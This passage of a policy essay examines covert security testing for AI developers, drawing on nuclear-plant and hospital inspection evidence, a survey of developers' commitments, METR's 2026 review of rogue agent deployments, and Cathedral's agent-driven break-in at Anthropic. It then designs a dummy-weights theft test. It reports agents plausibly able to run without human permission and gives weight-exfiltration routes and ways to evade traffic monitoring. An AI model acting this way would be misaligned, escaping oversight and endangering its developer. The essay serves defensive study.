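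This was a single exercise, and nobody repeated it with guards who had no advance information. The computer's forecast may simply have been wrong. The guards also knew they were in an exercise, so the case concerns advance knowledge of the attackers' plan and provides little evidence about tests whose existence is secret.

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom said that managers had been passing on secret details about the exercises since the mid-1980s, such as which wall the attackers would come through and whether they would stage a diversion. For one exercise around the end of 2000, the guards reportedly learned the target and the exact number of attackers three weeks ahead. Others said managers swapped in their best people or kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some guards reportedly used tape, mud or Vaseline to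 cover the sensors that register simulated gunshots. The DOE Office of Inspector General found no documents to confirm any of this, and two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything, but the office considered the testimony credible.

The guard company, Wackenhut, had a motive to cheat because the department considered its performance when setting its fee, and it had an opportunity because it helped plan the exercises in which its own guards took part.

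There was another leak in 2012, when inspectors came to Y-12 a month after a real security breach. Late on the evening of 29 August, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard supervisor's patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it got there. The inspectors had sent the test in an encrypted email to trusted agents, including some at the company running the plant, and asked them to check it for accuracy. That company forwarded it to a manager at the guard company who was not a trusted agent. It went from him to other officers, who handed it out with the answers as a study aid. The guard company's staff said they had not meant to cheat, which the Office of Inspector General found hard to believe.

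The inspectors had involved the contractors because federal officials at the plant often did not know enough about its security to check the questions themselves. The agency in charge of the plant blamed a contractor official for abusing a trusted agent's position, while the Inspector General also blamed the government's dependence on the company it was testing. An AI developer's control team could face the same problem if only the engineers who guard the model weights know enough to judge whether a test plan is safe and realistic.

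### Hospital inspections with and without notice

Hospitals provide far larger numbers than nuclear plants. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Miller explains in *Under Scrutiny* that a hospital that does badly can face penalties, lose its accreditation or, in extreme cases, close.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, examined whether patients fared differently while inspectors were there. They used records from 2008 to 2012 for patients at 1,984 hospitals who were insured by Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people. They compared 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks with 1,462,339 admissions in the three weeks before and after. Because hospitals do not choose the inspection week, the two groups should be alike,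 and their ages, illnesses and treatments were similar.

Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused the whole gap, about 290 fewer patients died, though the confidence interval runs from about 25 to 540. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real dates gave a larger fall than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% in inspection weeks.

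Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in what inspectors check most closely, such as infections caught in hospital. They suspect that doctors and nurses paid more attention because inspectors were watching. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left.

This study compares weeks when hospital staff knew inspectors were watching with other weeks. It is often relevant to arguments for surprise, but it doesn't compare surprise visits with announced ones. The visits are unannounced, but the whole hospital knows about them once the inspectors walk in. The result therefore supports keeping a test secret while it is running, which requires a covert test rather than a surprise inspection.

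In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) directly compared unannounced and announced inspections in a randomised trial in Denmark. Of the country's 30 public hospitals, 23 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take place on the two days before it. It did for the announced group, but the inspectors arrived at the other hospitals about three months early.

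Pairs of inspectors, a doctor and a nurse, checked 113 points in each department they visited and produced 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals with an unannounced visit fell short of full compliance in 4.0% of ratings, and those with an announced visit in 3.5%. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.54). A separate analysis of the rules most critical to patient safety also found no significant difference.

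Ehlers and colleagues had expected failures to double from 5% to 10% when hospitals had no notice. Their result makes a difference that large unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer failures in unannounced visits to 2.5 points more. An increase of 2.5 points would still be large, since it would raise the failure rate from 3.5% to 6.0%. Ratings from the same hospital also resembled each other much more than the researchers had assumed, so the 16,202 ratings carry less information than that many independent ratings would.

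The hospitals also had little to gain from preparing, because the researchers had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation. Managers who knew the date may not have prepared, in which case both groups effectively received an unannounced visit. The researchers raise this possibility, but they could not confirm rumours that hospitals had agreed not to prepare.

Other evidence on hospitals is more limited but points the other way. An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues describe as the only previous empirical study, suggested that more organisations would fail their accreditation if inspectors came at short notice. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* follows one hospital over several years. Its performance rose steeply before the inspection, dropped immediately afterwards and then levelled off, with some of the gain remaining. Results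 from a single hospital are not conclusive, but this is the pattern one would expect if people prepare for a known inspection date.

Regulators have expanded short-notice and surprise inspections without waiting for better evidence. Australia made short-notice inspections compulsory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for a new study. Short notice there can mean 48 hours. The new study concerns the effect on hospitals' safety culture, which the Danish trial did not examine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has announced more surprise inspections of foreign factories, which used to get notice when American ones did not. Its stated reason is fairness between the two.

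### Why notice mattered in some cases and not in others

The results conflict less than they seem to, because people in each case knew different things and had different reasons to act on them. The Y-12 guards knew how the attackers would behave, and their employer's fee was at stake. Staff at the American hospitals knew only that inspectors were in the building, but their hospital could lose its accreditation if the week went badly. The Danish managers knew the date, but little depended on what happened that day.

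The effect of a warning also depends on how long it takes to prepare. A guard who knows which wall the attackers will use can be in place within minutes, and a nurse can concentrate harder immediately. But many hospital standards concern routines that staff either follow all year or don't, and Danish hospitals already met nearly all of the standards, so a warning could hardly have improved their results by much.

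Cyber defences differ in how quickly they can be improved. With a day's notice, a bank can put its best analysts on the night shift, tell the helpdesk to ring back every caller and make sure that someone reads the alerts. It can't divide its network or find every old password in that time. A short warning would therefore spoil the test of people and procedures but leave most technical findings intact. With six months' notice, the bank could also repair some of the technical weaknesses, which would make the test less informative but the bank safer, provided that the repairs last.

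This suggests that secrecy is most useful when the test measures how people react and the organisation has a strong reason to look good. Both conditions would apply to an AI developer whose regulator or customers would see the results. However, none of these cases compares a covert and an announced cyber attack on the same organisation, so the size of the effect in cyber security is unknown.

### How little a few attacks can prove

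Suppose a company undergoes a covert test with a single attack, and its defenders catch it. A company that catches only one such attack in twenty would get the same result 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% level of confidence, the success rules out only detection rates below 5%.

More attacks narrow the range. If defenders catch each attack with probability *p*, independently of the others, they catch *n* in a row with probability *p* to the power *n*. The lowest catch rate that the result does not rule out is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. For ten catches out of ten, that is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 74%. If the defenders miss every attack, the same reasoning applied to misses gives the highest catch rate that the result does not rule out.

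| Number of attacks | If defenders catch all, the detection rate is at least | If defenders miss all, the detection rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

If the defenders miss one of ten attacks, the lower limit falls from 74% to about 61%. A bank that faces three attacks every three years would need about 60 years to collect the 59 successes in the last row, and its systems, staff and attackers would all have changed long before then.

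When every attempt has been caught, the "rule of three" estimates the highest plausible miss rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. After ten catches in a row, it gives 30%, close to the exact 95% limit of 26%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against multiplying such limits. If an attacker must get past two separate controls, and each has stopped ten attacks out of ten, multiplying 26% by 26% gives a limit of about 7% on the chance of passing both. This is more pessimistic than a 95% limit should be, because both controls would have to be near their worst plausible miss rates at once.

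Even the figures in the table hold only if the attacks are independent draws from all the attacks the company might face. In a covert test they are not independent, because the same analysts face all three scenarios, and once they catch one they will probably look harder for the next. We therefore learn less from three attacks in one test than from three attacks in separate years.

The choice of attacks is the larger problem. The scenarios imitate capable attackers, and the testers may receive leg-ups. A company may face thousands of clumsy attacks for every one this skilled, so the test can make its defences look worse than they are against ordinary attacks. The test can also make them look better than they are, if the company steers the testers away from its weakest systems or if the most dangerous attackers use a method the testers didn't think of. More tests of the same kind would not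 remove either bias. The tested companies are also not a random sample. UK regulators choose which firms to test under CBEST, and CISA ran a later test, described in its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, at the organisation's request.

None of this weakens a finding that a particular vulnerability exists. SILENTSHIELD's testers had to find the old password file only once to show that an intruder could use it. Covert tests are good at revealing that a defence can fail, and a company can act on such a finding straight away. But they are a poor measure of how often the defence will hold, which is what a board or regulator would most like to know before declaring a company secure.

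### Whether tested firms suffer fewer breaches

The main weakness of the evidence is that no published study seems to show that firms which undergo covert tests suffer fewer real breaches than similar firms which don't. According to a 2022 IBM report cited by the security company Trend Micro, red team testing cut the average total cost of a data breach by $204,375. That figure doesn't show how many breaches there were. Companies that pay for red teams probably also spend more on other defences, which could explain the saving.

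There is better evidence that tests lead to repairs. CISA reports that the organisation in the SILENTSHIELD test removed more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary and rebuilt whole groups of servers from scratch. During the three months of joint work, its defenders became measurably faster at responding to known techniques and found methods they had previously missed. The Bank of England observed in its 2023 review that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated simulated attackers. Both observations make it plausible that testing also helps against real attackers, but neither is based on a count of real attacks.

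Such a count would be hard to do fairly. Regulators test the most important firms, which criminals and foreign states also most want to attack, so tested firms might suffer more breaches even if the tests work. A firm that improves its monitoring after a test will also discover intrusions it would once have missed, and its recorded breaches may rise for that reason alone. Firms don't publish every breach, and serious breaches are rare.

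Regulators could avoid the first of these problems by randomly choosing which of several similar firms to test first and comparing that group with the firms still waiting. With only about a dozen tests a year, they might wait a long time for enough serious breaches to compare. They could get a partial answer sooner by giving both groups the same small covert exercise and measuring how long each firm takes to notice it.

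## How AI developers' security is tested today

No AI developer appears to have published an account of a covert test like those that regulators require of large banks. Developers rely instead on voluntary commitments, tests they commission but rarely describe, outside reviews whose terms they negotiate, and outsiders who attack their systems hoping for a reward. The best-documented recent attack on a developer's own systems came from such outsiders, and the two companies involved disagree about what happened.

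### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code was published on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which provides the official text, explains that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

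Under the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each company should decide which attackers its defences need to withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. To give the company confidence that its defences work, Appendix 4.5 calls for independent outside security reviews, frequent red-teaming, bug bounties and periodic personnel integrity testing.

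On paper, this covers much of the same ground as a bank's covert test, and it adds whether staff would sell their access, which the banking rules largely leave out. But the appendix doesn't specify whether the staff being tested must be unaware of the test. A company could hire a red team for two weeks, tell its defenders the dates, and still say that it had done the red-teaming. A bank that warned its defenders this way would risk having to repeat the test. Secrecy is probably implied for personnel integrity testing, because an employee who expects a fake bribe will turn it down.

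"Frequent" and "periodic" are also vague. The banking rules set how long the attack lasts, how often tests usually happen and how experienced the testers must be, while the appendix gives no figures for these. A company may also replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same aim. This flexibility is reasonable because companies' computer systems differ widely, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Signatories describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office, but the public sees a summary at most.

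The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted Appendix 4.5 too. The list does not include Meta or large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Meta still has to protect its most advanced models, but it has not promised to use these four checks.

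### What the five companies promise and report

Many developers also have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compares twelve of these policies. One common element is security measures to keep unauthorised people away from the model weights.

These policies and the companies' other publications are easy to misread because "red-teaming" has a second meaning in AI. It usually refers to attempts to make a model misbehave, such as by persuading it to give dangerous instructions. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe a lot of this testing. But a model could do well in all of it while its weights were stored on a poorly secured server, so a system card that mentions months of work by outside red-teamers may contain no evidence about the security of the company's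 network.

Of the five companies compared here, Anthropic made the most detailed promise about testing the network itself. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy said that the security programme for its more dangerous models should include periodic, broad tests by independent expert red-teamers. It did not require the programme to stop the most sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of any such red-team test. It now issues regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them, but those reviews cover automated research and misaligned models, not break-ins.

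Anthropic has been more open about its weaknesses in its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its planned share sale, which Johnson (2026) describes in *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO*. In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and may do so again, though it says it is actively improving its security. The admission shows that the company sometimes knows about a gap and accepts it, but not that it is less secure than its rivals, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. A covert test would be of limited use against such gaps unless it persuaded managers that the gaps were worse than they had thought.

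In March 2025, OpenAI announced that the security company SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on its office network, its cloud systems and the systems that serve customers. One aim was to improve detection, which suggests that the defenders did not always know about the attacks in advance, but OpenAI didn't say so. It has not published what the testers gained access to. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI also promised regular third-party security audits and periodic public summaries of the findings.

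Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models with dangerous capabilities, but it contains no results from attacks on the company. Google as a whole has its own red team, which described at least one covert exercise in the company's 2022 video series *Hacking Google*. Team members recalled sending employees USB-powered plasma globes as gifts. Plugging one in gave the testers access to the employee's computer, which they used to look for the designs of a new product. The exercise is old, though, and an in-house team ran it against a target that was not an AI model.

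Meta and xAI have published less. Meta promised in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework to protect its most dangerous models against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI stated that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. A covert test would be a good way to check this strong claim, but xAI gave no test results to support it.

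In early 2026, a METR researcher tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring with the company's cooperation. OpenAI agreed to a similar exercise later that year.

| Developer | Outside red-teaming of company systems | Was it covert? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, of some internal monitoring; its 2025 policy called for broader tests | Not reported | An account of the monitoring test; no results from broader ones |
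| OpenAI | Yes, simulated attacks by SpecterOps and a test of internal monitoring | Not reported | An announcement of the attacks, without results; an account of the monitoring test |
| Google DeepMind | None reported | In-house tests at Google include covert ones | A film about past exercises |
| Meta | None reported | – | Its policy only |
| xAI | None reported | – | Its policy only |

The gaps in the table don't prove that the tests never took place. Large technology companies often hire red teams and have good reason not to publish a list of their weaknesses. Banks keep their results confidential too, but UK regulators publish annual summaries, and there is no equivalent for AI developers.

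### METR's access to four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the closest thing to an outside examination of several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not. The report is about risks from the companies' own AI agents, not from thieves or dishonest employees. It assesses whether the agents they use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

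Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which confidential details could be made public, METR wrote the public report.

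The companies had no right to approve the public report. This made METR more independent than it was under earlier arrangements, when it had to submit some of its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The companies kept considerable control in other ways. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves. METR agreed to mention such cuts only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, none of the missing information was important to those conclusions.

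METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to a cut, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

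A bank facing a compulsory test can't withdraw quietly when the results look bad. The more important difference here is that the companies in METR's project knew what METR was studying and when, and supplied much of the evidence themselves. Even an accurate description of a company's monitoring can leave out problems the company doesn't know about, such as nobody reading the alerts at weekends.

METR concluded that the agents in use in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Like the banking tests, the project examines a whole company at regular intervals instead of a single product before its release. This is useful because many of the weaknesses that covert tests find,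 such as old passwords or an unclear chain of command, have nothing to do with any particular model.

An organisation that examines several developers collects their secrets in one place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name, much as a bank's control team does. In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key giving access to publicly available models and that attackers had later probed its public systems. It believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. A red team that had just broken into several AI companies would be a more attractive target than METR.

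### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems

On 26 October 2026, The Washington Post reported Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 retell the Post's story.

Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty.

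According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Cathedral then turned to commercial products that Anthropic and other companies buy for administration and sales. Its AI agents found flaws in these products and took less than 12 hours to find a way to sensitive information. Cathedral has not named the suppliers, for security reasons, but says it informed them.

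The agents got into a limited part of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Besides the pay details, meeting notes and internal chats, these systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic says the agents did not reach its source code, the model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity and it cut off the access the same day, but it is unclear whether that means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. Anthropic also switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. It informed federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

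The 12-hour figure, which has attracted most of the attention, covers only the route that worked and leaves out days of failed attempts. It also measures the time to reach office data, not the weights. That data could still help an attacker, who could use salary details and internal chats to write convincing phishing emails, or might find a password in them. Nobody knows how much further the agents could have gone. In a covert test, the red team would have continued from there towards a flag placed among the weights, while a control team watched.

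### The dispute over what Cathedral did

Cathedral argues in its draft that the case reveals a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. It writes that every American company should take warning if flaws in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules, disclosing too little and exaggerating the implications for national security. The start-up answered that it had followed good research practice.

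Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that everyone finds it hard to manage the risks of connecting outside applications to a company's systems, but that Anthropic could have done better. 凤凰网 reports that an Anthropic employee who publicly resigned in September had criticised the company for, among other things, relying on conventional commercial software. At least one insider was therefore worried about this type of weakness before the break-in became public.

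Cathedral also had reasons to play up its success. It has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with it. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer. According to Yildirim, he was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic earlier in the year. None of this makes the findings false, and Anthropic confirmed the main ones. But under the banking rules, a control team would have had to consider such ties before hiring Cathedral and might well have chosen someone else.

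Anthropic had its own reasons to play the case down, since its filing for the share sale became public at about the same time. Each company therefore has a stake in how it describes the parts of the case that only it can know about.

### How the case differs from a covert test

| | Covert test under the EU's banking rules | Cathedral's attack on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The board approves the scope of each test | A standing invitation to researchers |
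| Control team | A few insiders follow the attack and can stop it | None |
| Target | Flags on critical systems | Whatever the agents could reach within the bounty's rules |
| Choice of testers | Checks on experience, insurance and conflicts of interest | Cathedral chose itself |
| Contact during the attack | At least weekly | None reported |
| Record of the attack | The red team logs everything it does | Anthropic says that Cathedral's account is incomplete |
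| Joint review | The two teams replay the attack together | None reported |
| Results | Confidential, but the authority sees them | A draft circulated in the government and reached the press |

Without a control team, nobody at Anthropic could tell the defenders to let the attack continue under supervision. The defenders ended the attack by closing the route, which was the right response to an unknown intruder. The case therefore provides some evidence about the edge of the network, but almost none about the defences nearest the model weights.

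The dispute over the rules arose for a similar reason. A bounty's rules have to suit every researcher who might take part, so they can't specify in advance what a particular team may do after getting into a particular system. In a covert test, the plan would have listed the forbidden methods and the limits on reading personal data, and the testers could have phoned the control team when they found the salary records.

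A joint review would have been most useful for judging Anthropic's monitoring. "Some of the activity" could mean that the monitoring detected two of fifty steps or forty-five. Anthropic can count its alerts, but it can't work out what proportion of the steps it missed unless Cathedral has disclosed them all.

A covert test at Anthropic could have used the same route, through a supplier, as is already allowed in tests of banks. The suppliers would have to agree to the test in advance, which could be difficult if dozens of companies provide the office software.

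Cathedral's attack was more realistic than a covert test in some respects. Nobody inside Anthropic could warn the defenders, because nobody knew when Cathedral would attack, and no insider gave the agents a working account when they got stuck. There was also no control team to stop a warning from leaving the company, and Anthropic did inform federal officials. There is no public information on how long that took or whether Anthropic already knew who the intruders were.

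Attacks of this kind will probably become more common. Yildirim mentions a separate "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and 凤凰网 reports that the hackers used Anthropic's Claude. According to Johnson, Anthropic warns investors in its filing that researchers have used its models to find and exploit flaws at other companies, including other AI developers, sometimes under authorised bounties.

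AI agents make such attempts cheaper, so developers may learn about more of their security flaws without paying for a long test. But more bounty hunters mean more alerts that look like real attacks. An analyst who has already traced ten strange logins to friendly researchers may assume that the eleventh is friendly too. A company with only a bounty program has no red team log to check that login against, so it can't confirm the login was friendly until a researcher reports it.

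## Testing whether model weights can be stolen

Cathedral's agents reached only office data, so their attack did not show whether an intruder at Anthropic could have gone on to steal the model weights. A covert test could check this by having testers try to steal a dummy file. How secure weights are depends on the attacker, and developers and analysts often use RAND's five security levels to specify which attackers they mean.

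### Five levels and five attackers

The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then estimated which classes of attacker could use each one. A system reaches a level on the scale if it can probably stop the matching class of attacker. The table gives figures from this report, as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

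| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have their access instead |
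| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude whatever the attacker already has. A state with a stock of undisclosed software flaws can reuse them cheaply, so RAND warns against judging a defence by what it would cost to break from scratch. The top states can each run more than 100 SL4 attacks a year.

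The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the defences listed for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly" be claimed to stop most such operations.

### Where developers stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by an outside analyst, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. It also credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4, including a limit on outgoing data, though Anthropic enforces that limit in the network and SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

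Anthropic describes its own protections slightly less favourably. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, Anthropic designed them to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer meets that higher standard. But RAND's SL3 covers insiders, even a senior member of the research team, so a company that leaves out the most sophisticated insiders may fall short of it.

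The same document lists ten controls on the weights, such as approval by two people and hardware security keys. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have gaps.

Anthropic (2026) has set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for most of a long list of security improvements. It has also built prototypes of isolated working environments to see how much they would slow its researchers. The prototypes lack the physical security that real ones would need. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Google DeepMind had planned only as far as SL4, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis of earlier company policies.

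In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop. RAND's more recent *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that relies on proven technology, including one-way data links. Such a centre could run a model but would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

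### Choosing the attackers and the routes

The threat intelligence provider would begin by identifying who wants the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models. The accusation is not about stolen weights, but the provider could use it to identify who might want them. Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as it closes the easier ways of copying a model.

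Each scenario should specify the RAND class of attacker it imitates, so that the board can tell what a good result means. The SL3 attacker, a team of ten professionals working for several months, is the obvious choice for a first test. A hired team can come fairly close to that capability, and analysts place the companies' security at roughly SL3.

| Route | How the test starts | What it measures | Where the testers stop |
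|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | The control team supplies a researcher's account | How close one account gets to the weights | Before opening any real weights |
| Supplier | The testers use a supplier's access, with its agreement | How far the developer trusts the supplier's software | At the edge of the supplier's other customers |
| Bribed employee | An employee who is in on the test follows the testers' orders | Whether one person can copy weights alone | Before asking any other employee to break a rule |
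| Physical access | The testers try to enter an office or data centre | Whether guards, locks and colleagues stop them | At a marked cabinet, without unplugging anything |

In the bribery scenario, the testers assume that a bribe has worked, without offering anybody money, and examine how much it would help an attacker steal the weights. At SL3 it should help little, because RAND wants even authorised researchers to work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Making a full copy should require approval from several people, including a senior executive.

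All four routes concern theft. A test under the EU's banking rules would also need scenarios in which an attacker alters the model or makes it unavailable.

### The dummy file

The flag is a file that looks like the weights of a valuable model but is worthless. It should be a realistic size, and RAND notes that some leading models already take up a terabyte or more. The company stores it in the same system as the real weights, under the same encryption, access rules and monitoring. The testers can then carry out the whole theft, including the transfer to an outside server the control team has approved, without moving any real weights.

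Random data is enough if the testers only have to take an encrypted file, since encrypted weights look random too. If the scenario includes decrypting the file, the company could use an already published model, which will load properly and harm nobody if it leaks. The control team should also scatter a secret pattern through the file so that they can tell if a fragment found later in a log or on a forgotten server came from the test.

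RAND suggests a similar file for another purpose. At SL3, it recommends traps for intruders, such as a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has reason to visit. Any contact with the file sets off an alarm. Many of RAND's experts doubted that such traps work. The flag in a covert test must not have its own alarm, because the company would then be testing the alarm rather than the protection of its weights.

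Planting the file could reveal the test. Somebody has to approve adding a terabyte of data to the company's most closely watched storage, and a curious researcher may ask which model it is. The people who normally approve copies would have to join the control team or believe a cover story, such as that the company is archiving an abandoned training run.

There is also a safety problem, because any route to the dummy probably leads to the real weights as well. Testers who reach the real files should record that they could have opened them, but not open them. The control team should watch those files and cut off the testers if they touch one.

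The testers' report should record separately whether they reached the weights file, read it and got it out of the network. It should also record when the first alert appeared, when a person looked at it and when somebody cut the connection. How much those times matter depends on how long the theft takes.

### Twenty-eight hours for a terabyte

Copying a terabyte at 10 megabytes a second takes just under 28 hours. If the testers start at 18:00 on a Friday, they finish at about 21:45 on Saturday. Because the transfer runs through every shift and lasts more than a day, a company that reviews its traffic logs daily and can act at weekends has a good chance of stopping it.

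That assumes the monitoring can recognise the transfer. Suppose the cluster normally sends 10 gigabytes a second to customers and other sites, and the theft adds 0.1% to that. Nobody watching the total would notice. But if the stolen account normally sends 5 gigabytes a day, the theft adds 864 gigabytes a day, more than 170 times its usual traffic, which would be obvious to anyone watching that account. A covert test shows whether the analysts watch the total or the individual accounts.

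Twenty-eight hours is also too optimistic. RAND points out that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, a thief who can shrink the file first needs to send only 250 gigabytes, which takes about seven hours. Some models consist of many partly separate sections, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs to send at most a tenth of the file's size, which here is 100 gigabytes.

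| Outgoing data | 1 TB (whole file) | 250 GB (4-bit copy) | 100 GB (cautious assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB a second | 17 minutes | 4 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 100 MB a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 MB a second | 12 days | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 50 GB a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

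The control team should decide beforehand how much of the dummy must be taken to count as a theft. An analyst who cuts the connection after eight hours has prevented the theft if the threshold is the whole terabyte, but has acted five hours too late if it is 100 gigabytes.

A thief could stay within the account's normal traffic by sending only 5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a twelve-week test would be long enough to send the 4-bit copy, which would take 50 days, but not the whole file, which would take 200.

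The last two rows show the effect of a strict limit on outgoing data. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to cap everything that leaves the protected area, for example at 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years. If the company bases the 5% on the cautious size of 100 gigabytes, stealing those 100 gigabytes would also take 20 years.

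The monthly figure matches two of RAND's other suggestions. At SL3, up to 50 researchers might each receive a quota of one gigabyte a month to experiment freely with the weights, so an attacker who controlled all their accounts would have 50 gigabytes a month. At SL5, 50 gigabytes may leave a completely isolated network each month, but several people have to review and approve every transfer.

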